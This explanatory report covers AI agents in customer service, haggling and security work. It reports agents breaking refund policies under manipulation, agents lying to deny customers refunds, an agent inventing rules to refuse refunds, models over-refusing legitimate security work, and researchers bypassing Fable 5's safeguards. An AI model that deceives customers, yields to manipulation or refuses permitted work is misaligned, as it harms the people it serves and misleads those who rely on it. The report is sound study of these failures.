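Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes and thinks the CEO may have done more harm than good. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, so we can't tell from the shop's results how much each one mattered. Employees had also grown tired of asking for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the agent had become no firmer.

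The agents remained easy to mislead. An employee convinced the shop agent, without evidence, that a colleague had won an election to be its CEO. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they found their own ways to get free goods.

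The shop is good evidence that these failures happen with real people, money and goods. But many of the customers worked for an AI company and were testing the agent for fun, so the shop is a poor guide to how often the failures would happen elsewhere.

### Simulated customers who want an exception

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapted τ-bench, a test in which one language model plays a customer and another plays a service agent with tools and a written policy. In 20 airline cases, the customer wanted something the policy forbade, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. In 30 retail cases, the agent had to verify the customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it failed the task in some other way.

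The researchers compared a direct customer, who asks without special tactics, with a strategic one, who studies the policy and plans what to say. They ran each case four times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the policy when GPT-4o played the customer. The middle column instead gives the percentage of airline cases in which the strategic customer succeeded at least once in four runs.

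| Agent | Airline, direct | Airline, strategic | Airline, strategic, four tries | Retail, direct | Retail, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.3 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 58.8 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 31.7 |

Airline agents broke the policy about half the time when the customer simply asked them to, so they often fail to apply the rules at all, and this is much of the problem. Planning made a large difference against GPT-4o but almost none against DeepSeek-V3.

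Only 17 of the 20 airline requests succeeded against GPT-4o within four tries. If every request had a 70% chance of success on each try, nearly all 20 would have succeeded, so some requests were harder than others. A designer can use such tests to find the rules that need extra protection.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three changes to the agents' prompts. Telling an agent that the policy took priority over the customer had little effect. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply helped most, but the strategic customer still succeeded within four tries in more than 80% of cases.

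The strategic customer could read the whole policy, which real customers often cannot. When the researchers removed the component that analysed the policy, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70% to 55%. Keeping the policy secret might therefore help a little, at least until customers learn the rules by trial and error.

All five agents used models from 2024. Newer models may do better, but they are not necessarily harder to manipulate. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested several later models with 100 manipulative messages across ten kinds of customer service. After adjusting for differences between services and judges, Zhang estimated success rates from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. The messages succeeded more often against GPT-5 (22.5%) than against the older GPT-4o (8.5%).

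Zhang's rates are not comparable with those in the table, because Zhang scored only the first reply and the agents had no tools, so a success in that test is an improper promise rather than a payment. Airline support was again the weakest, at about 56%, but each service had only about ten messages, so the ranking may reflect the messages chosen.

The written policy also affects the results. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) requires that an agent following the policy can resolve every task, however hard the simulated customer pushes. As with minimax regret, this prevents a test from rewarding impossible demands. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines vague policies, where what looks like the agent's error may be an ambiguity in the rules.

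### Customers who are only difficult

Customers can be difficult without wanting anything improper. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who asked for unavailable services, went off topic, lost their temper or sent incomplete messages. They tested five models on 89 booking tasks and 157 airline and retail tasks, with four trials of each.

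Customers who wandered off the subject lowered the agents' success rates the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers. For Qwen3-235B, success on the booking tasks fell from 77.8% to 57.3%. Angry customers made the agents apologise much more, which used up steps the agents needed to finish the task.

Training reduced these losses. A small model trained only on cooperative customers completed 91.6% of their bookings, but only 61.2% when customers also asked for unavailable services. Adding such difficult customers to the training data raised completion to 85.7% with them and to 93.5% with cooperative customers. Performance probably improved with both groups because they want the same bookings. A customer seeking an undeserved refund wants a different outcome from a cooperative one, so this result may not apply there.

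### Agents that haggle

Haggling is a clearer case of partial opposition. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models play both buyer and seller in negotiations over real products. Buyers had budgets ranging from well below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price, and sellers were told never to sell below cost.

Sellers broke the rule in 0.3% of cases with o4-mini and 7.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. Most sellers broke it more often when the buyer's budget was below cost, which is when they should have walked away. In deals with a strong buyer, weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average than a strong seller.

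A seller that holds firm on price can also make less profit overall. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed so few sales that its total profit was lower than that of several more flexible models. Zhu and colleagues call the game zero-sum. That is true of the price once a sale is certain, but a failed negotiation can leave both sides worse off.

Simulated buyers may be easier or harder to deal with than real ones. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller against buyers whose budgets the software enforces, so the seller can't profit from buyers who overspend by mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer with a hidden budget of $38.37 opens at $10.45 for an item listed at $34.99. Real buyers may also overspend, bluff or leave in annoyance.

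In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' real belongings on their behalf for a week in December 2025 and made 186 deals. These trades show that agents can complete ordinary sales, but colleagues have less reason to cheat each other than strangers do.

### Agents that deny customers what they are owed

A designer who sees an agent give away its stock might tell it to protect the company's money. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests how this can affect honest customers. The researchers gave 18 models a business reason to deny a remedy, such as a refund to the customer's card, but no instruction to lie. They first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and scored only the cases where it answered correctly.

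On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases. The rate was zero for GPT-5.5, at most 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and over 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models were instructed to deny the remedy and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%.

With the 11 models that lied most, customers who started with little trust in the agent caught 72% of the lies, while those who started with high trust caught 32%. The customers were simulated, and the researchers chose how trust affected them, so real people might behave differently. Still, a company that tests only whether its agent resists manipulation could fail to notice if it cheats the customers who trust it most.

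### Limits outside the model

In all these tests, the outcome depends on the model's judgement. A designer can reduce this dependence by building limits into the software that carries out the agent's decisions. For example, the agent may propose a $500 refund, but the payment system pays only what its own rules allow, whatever the customer has said to the agent.

A permission check blocks an action until a recorded condition is met. In the retail simulations, the order system could have rejected every change until the identity check succeeded, so no conversation could have made the agent skip it. A price floor would have blocked the sales below cost that Zhu and colleagues observed. Other requests depend on facts that are not in the records, such as a passenger's illness, and need evidence or a person's judgement.

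A refund cap puts a limit on losses even if the agent grants every request. With a cap of $20 per customer and 10,000 customers, the most the shop can lose through refunds is

$$10{,}000\times\$20=\$200{,}000$$

If all 10,000 customers exploit the cap fully, the loss is $10{,}000\times\$20=\$200{,}000$. If 2% do, the loss is $200\times\$20=\$4{,}000$. The first figure requires no assumption about how customers behave. The second depends on the 2%, which could rise if people share the trick, and at 10% the loss would be $20,000. The two figures correspond respectively to the box and budgeted uncertainty sets in robust optimisation.

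The cap has to apply to each customer over a fixed period, because a cap on each claim would let one person claim repeatedly. It also has to count discounts, credits and free items together, or concessions may move from one form to another, as they did in Project Vend. A person who can open 50 accounts can still take $1,000.

The shop could add a total limit of, say, $5,000 a month. This would greatly reduce the worst possible loss, but 250 people claiming the full $20 each would use up the money and leave none for customers with genuine complaints.

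Human approval covers the cases that fixed rules handle badly. The software should decide when a person must approve something, since agents may ask for help too often or too rarely. Shim and colleagues excluded eight tasks whose correct outcome was a transfer to a human, because agents overused this option with difficult customers.

### What rigid limits cost

A shop that forbids all discounts loses some profitable sales. If it paid $60 for an item and lists it at $100, it gives up a $15 profit whenever it turns away a customer who would have paid $75.

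An agent can also create rigid rules from what it remembers. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents with memory, includes a case in which an agent turns a forum post into a rule to decline certain refund requests from anyone who returns more than 15% of their orders. That would penalise an honest customer who often buys shoes in two sizes and sends one pair back. The test also covers the opposite error, in which an agent remembers refunding lost parcels and starts refunding parcels that customers signed for. The scenarios are invented, so they do not show how common either error is.

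A refund cap mainly hurts customers who are owed more than it allows. Suppose the shop owes $60 each to 100 of its 10,000 customers. With a strict cap of $20, they together receive $4,000 less than they are owed. If half of them stop buying, and each would have brought in $150 of future profit, the shop loses $7,500.

The shop could instead have a person review every claim above $20, at $5 per review. If the 200 customers who exploit the cap also claim more than $20, the shop pays $1,500 for 300 reviews. Assuming the reviewers always decide correctly, it also pays the $4,000 it owes, for a total of $5,500, so the reviews are worthwhile. But if each lost customer would have brought in less than $110, the strict cap would be cheaper, even though the shop would still owe those customers the money.

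## Reports from deployed systems: what safeguards cost legitimate users

A shop can often check a refund claim against its own records, but a company that offers a general-purpose model usually has no records that would verify a request for help breaking into a computer. The person may be testing their employer's systems or attacking someone else's, and can send the same words in either case. A policy based on those words can't refuse help to attackers without also refusing it to legitimate testers.

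A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, for instance by making the program crash, and an exploit uses the flaw to steal data or take control of a machine. Defenders write proofs of concept to decide which flaws to fix first, and companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems before criminals do.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could be routine testing or the start of a break-in. Linder and colleagues also wrote two prompts that asked for identical actions but had different introductions, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Because an attacker can easily change an introduction, they advise companies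 to judge a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose. Companies can use the content to assess how dangerous a request is, but not to identify who sent it.

### What users and companies report

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, August 2026), an essay for Cisco's Talos security group, is named for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. The main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 during a test. When Hugging Face asked a commercial model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that most organisations could not have switched on short notice, because they have no experience hosting models.

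The essay gives a second-hand account of one incident and contains no refusal rates. The problem seems wider, since Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

People who take apart their own devices have also complained. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a user who said OpenAI had banned their account after they used Codex, its coding agent, to study Samsung televisions. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code said it refused when they tried to decompile software (turn a finished program back into readable code). Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that Codex does not prohibit reverse engineering, that the blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing them.

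The users' stories are anecdotes, and outsiders cannot check what else those users did with their accounts. The engineer's reply is better evidence that mistakes happened, but it doesn't show how often. A mistaken ban is much worse for the user than a mistaken refusal because they lose the service for every other purpose too.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags. Like the flag rates of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, it does not show how much the safeguards affect people who work in sensitive fields. Biologists encountered the safeguards often because Anthropic set Fable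 5 to pass on most biology and chemistry requests at launch.

Anthropic defends starting with a very broad biology classifier by arguing that the alternative was to hold the model back until the classifier was more precise. Although a perfect classifier would have served them better, biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the launch.

A user can also trigger a safeguard without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An analyst who uploads malicious code and asks what it does might set them off. According to the same page, Anthropic charges for some requests it blocks before the model replies, but only in the categories where false alarms are rarest. Cybersecurity is not one of those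 categories, which suggests that false alarms are more common there.

### Measured refusal rates

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, with vague answers counted as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% for malware analysis. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

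The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission or were doing defensive work, and 11.6% of the others. The gap may arise because students mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from refused prompts and resubmitted the prompts, which lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may come just from retrying.

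The best recent measurements come from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 430 security tasks. For each task, the researchers separately asked the models to find and explain a vulnerability, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. Three security experts rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker towards a working attack. The researchers counted all the explanations and the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept as safe, and the other 273 proofs of concept and all the exploits as risky.

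Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The next table shows how little most models distinguished between proofs of concept:

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
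| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra behaved almost as if it followed a rule of explaining vulnerabilities and refusing everything else. That rule would refuse 27% of the safe requests, and Astra refused only five more requests than the rule would.

Opus 5.5 refused 62% of the safe requests, which means it also refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a vulnerability. Anthropic says on its help page that people can use Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, so the classifiers seem to block work that the company means to allow. Saebo and colleagues counted a switch to an older model as a refusal, so in ordinary use many of the refused requests would have received a weaker answer instead of none.

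In 12 cases, the refusal came too late to protect anyone, because Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit.

In a smaller test with 50 tasks, mentioning a lab assignment in the prompt had opposite effects on two models. Opus 5.5's compliance with safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0%, which made it less useful to honest students. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%, so users could get more help with those requests by lying about their purpose.

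These rates do not measure how often working defenders meet refusals, because the tasks come from known vulnerabilities and hacking contests rather than a sample of real requests. The labels are also debatable, since two experts rating the same proof of concept agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82% of the time. Because every exploit is counted as risky, refusing an authorised penetration tester counts as a success.

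### Verified access

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Users regained access on July 1, 19 days later.

A company that can verify who its users are has more options than answering everyone or refusing everyone. As an invented example, suppose it receives 1,000 requests for an exploit, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers, and that an answer is worth 1 if it goes to a defender and −50 if it goes to an attacker. Answering everyone is worth 950 − 2,500 = −1,550, so the company does better to refuse everyone, which is worth 0. If it answers only people who pass an identity check, and 570 defenders and 1 attacker pass, the total is 570 − 50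 = 520.

The check shrinks the uncertainty set from everyone who can type the request to everyone who can pass the check. It can be imperfect, since the total stays positive until 12 attackers get through. But the 380 defenders who have not passed still get nothing. Attackers make up 11% of the people who have not passed, compared with 5% of the original group, so the company now has more reason to refuse them all.

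Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, and OpenAI's page on its Daybreak programme.

| Level of access | Main uses | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
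| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Individuals and organisations | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research | Organisations | None given |

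Someone who applies to Anthropic as an individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they use certain security measures, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. The security measures matter because an attacker who stole an account could do everything its owner had permission to do.

For Red Team access, Anthropic also requires background checks and proof of relevant work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of a job. A skilled tester who works alone cannot apply at this level, and neither can a new firm without an accreditation or a published discovery.

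Two days is a long wait during a break-in, so defenders have to apply in advance, when the delay matters less. Approval can also come faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later, though this is one anecdote from before Anthropic introduced the three levels. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some mistaken blocks.

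Users also give up some privacy to be verified. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can monitor for misuse. Its earlier application form excluded organisations whose data it did not keep, but the current rules admit some of them with an exemption. By default, OpenAI likewise does not include an agreement to keep no data. This could be a serious obstacle for a security firm that has promised to keep a client's break-in confidential.

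OpenAI's rules are stricter for its more capable models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6 Astra, unless their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red access, and the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red access and a separate approval.

Blue access may not help much with advanced work even on the older models. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* gives OpenAI's own test results for tasks such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95% of the requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% with Blue access. A penetration tester who qualifies only for Blue would gain almost nothing on these tasks.

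### Written rules for ambiguous requests

Developers also write rules for cases where they cannot verify the user. Anthropic's constitution asks the model to imagine many people sending the same message, which in effect tells it to maximise expected value over those people. In the example of 950 defenders and 50 attackers, the model should refuse to write the exploit. If the request is instead for a proof of concept that can only crash a program, the harm per attacker might be 5 instead of 50. Answering everyone is then worth 950 − 250 = 700, so the model should help, even though the same people are asking.

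Like the constitution, Anthropic's verification programme combines case-by-case judgement with fixed prohibitions. Permission to write exploits depends on the user's level of access, but the programme forbids a few activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, at every level.

Linder and colleagues combine the criteria in a single decision. They count the benefit of answering a kind of request across all its legitimate users. For the harm, they consider several attacks that the answer could support, and suggest using either the average harm or the worst. Suppose nine possible attacks each have a harm of 1 and a tenth has a harm of 100, so the average is 10.9. If the benefit is 20, a company that uses the average will answer, and one that uses the worst case will refuse. Linder and colleagues leave this choice to the company because it depends on how much risk the company will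 tolerate.

A developer can also train a model to give replies that fall between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Training penalizes replies that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious breaches, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. The model can therefore earn reward by giving a partial answer or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. If a partial answer to the exploit request is worth 0.4 to a defender and −2 to an attacker, giving it to everyone is worth 380 − 100 = 280, which is better than refusing or answering in full.

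However carefully a developer writes these rules, they matter only if the model gets to apply them, and a cruder filter can make most of the difficult decisions instead. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, only 28 of the 5,614 refusals from closed models came from the models themselves. Filters and switches to other models accounted for the rest.

Users also need to know when they are getting less than a full answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 initially did not tell users when it limited its help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised, saying it had made the wrong trade-off, and decided to make the limits visible. Users who don't know that an answer has been deliberately weakened may rely on it instead of looking for help elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

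### If attackers can use another model

The main objection to strict safeguards is that they slow down defenders while attackers use other models. Bianco points out that attackers can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses. Defenders often depend on commercial services, and if they also switch to open-weight models, the safeguard has delayed them without stopping anyone.

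There is some evidence for this. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused only 15 of 3,870 requests. They also had the highest success rates of the ten models, completing 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones in the part of the test where the researchers could check the results. There is less evidence that honest users are switching. Hugging Face switched during its emergency, and Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. Nobody seems to have counted how many other users have switched.

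The export controls on Fable 5 followed a case that also supports the objection. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's own account, then, the safeguard hindered honest programmers while blocking only help that attackers could get from other models. Anthropic had another reason to add it, since the government's concern about the technique had led to the model's suspension.

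Safeguards have a stronger justification if the guarded model is much better than the alternatives. Suppose that everyone who gets a refusal turns to an open-weight model, and let $g$ be how much more likely the guarded model is to succeed. In the example with 950 defenders and 50 attackers, treat the values of 1 and −50 as the results of a successful attempt. Refusing everyone prevents harm of $2{,}500g$. It costs the defenders $950g$ in lost successes, plus $s$ each for the trouble of switching. Refusal is therefore worthwhile if

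$$2{,}500g>950g+950s$$

With $s=0.2$, refusing prevents more harm than it causes defenders only if the guarded model is at least 12 percentage points more likely to succeed than the alternative. If the advantage is only 5 points, refusing prevents 125 units of harm but causes defenders a loss of about 238. At 40 points, it prevents 1,000 and causes a loss of 570. If switching is harder, as Bianco says it is for most organisations, the advantage must be larger, reaching at least 31 points with $s=0.5$. Verified access and automatic switching to an older model both reduce the loss to defenders, which makes safeguards easier to justify.

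The size of the advantage is uncertain. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, but this is a company's claim about its own product. The tests by Saebo and colleagues cannot determine the size of the advantage because most of the closed models never attempted the risky tasks. Those tasks also involved known vulnerabilities, and the strongest models may have their greatest advantage in finding new ones.

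The advantage also shrinks as open-weight models improve. Bianco thinks they have already closed most of the reasoning gap that once made refusals worth tolerating. A safeguard justified when a model is released may later burden only defenders.
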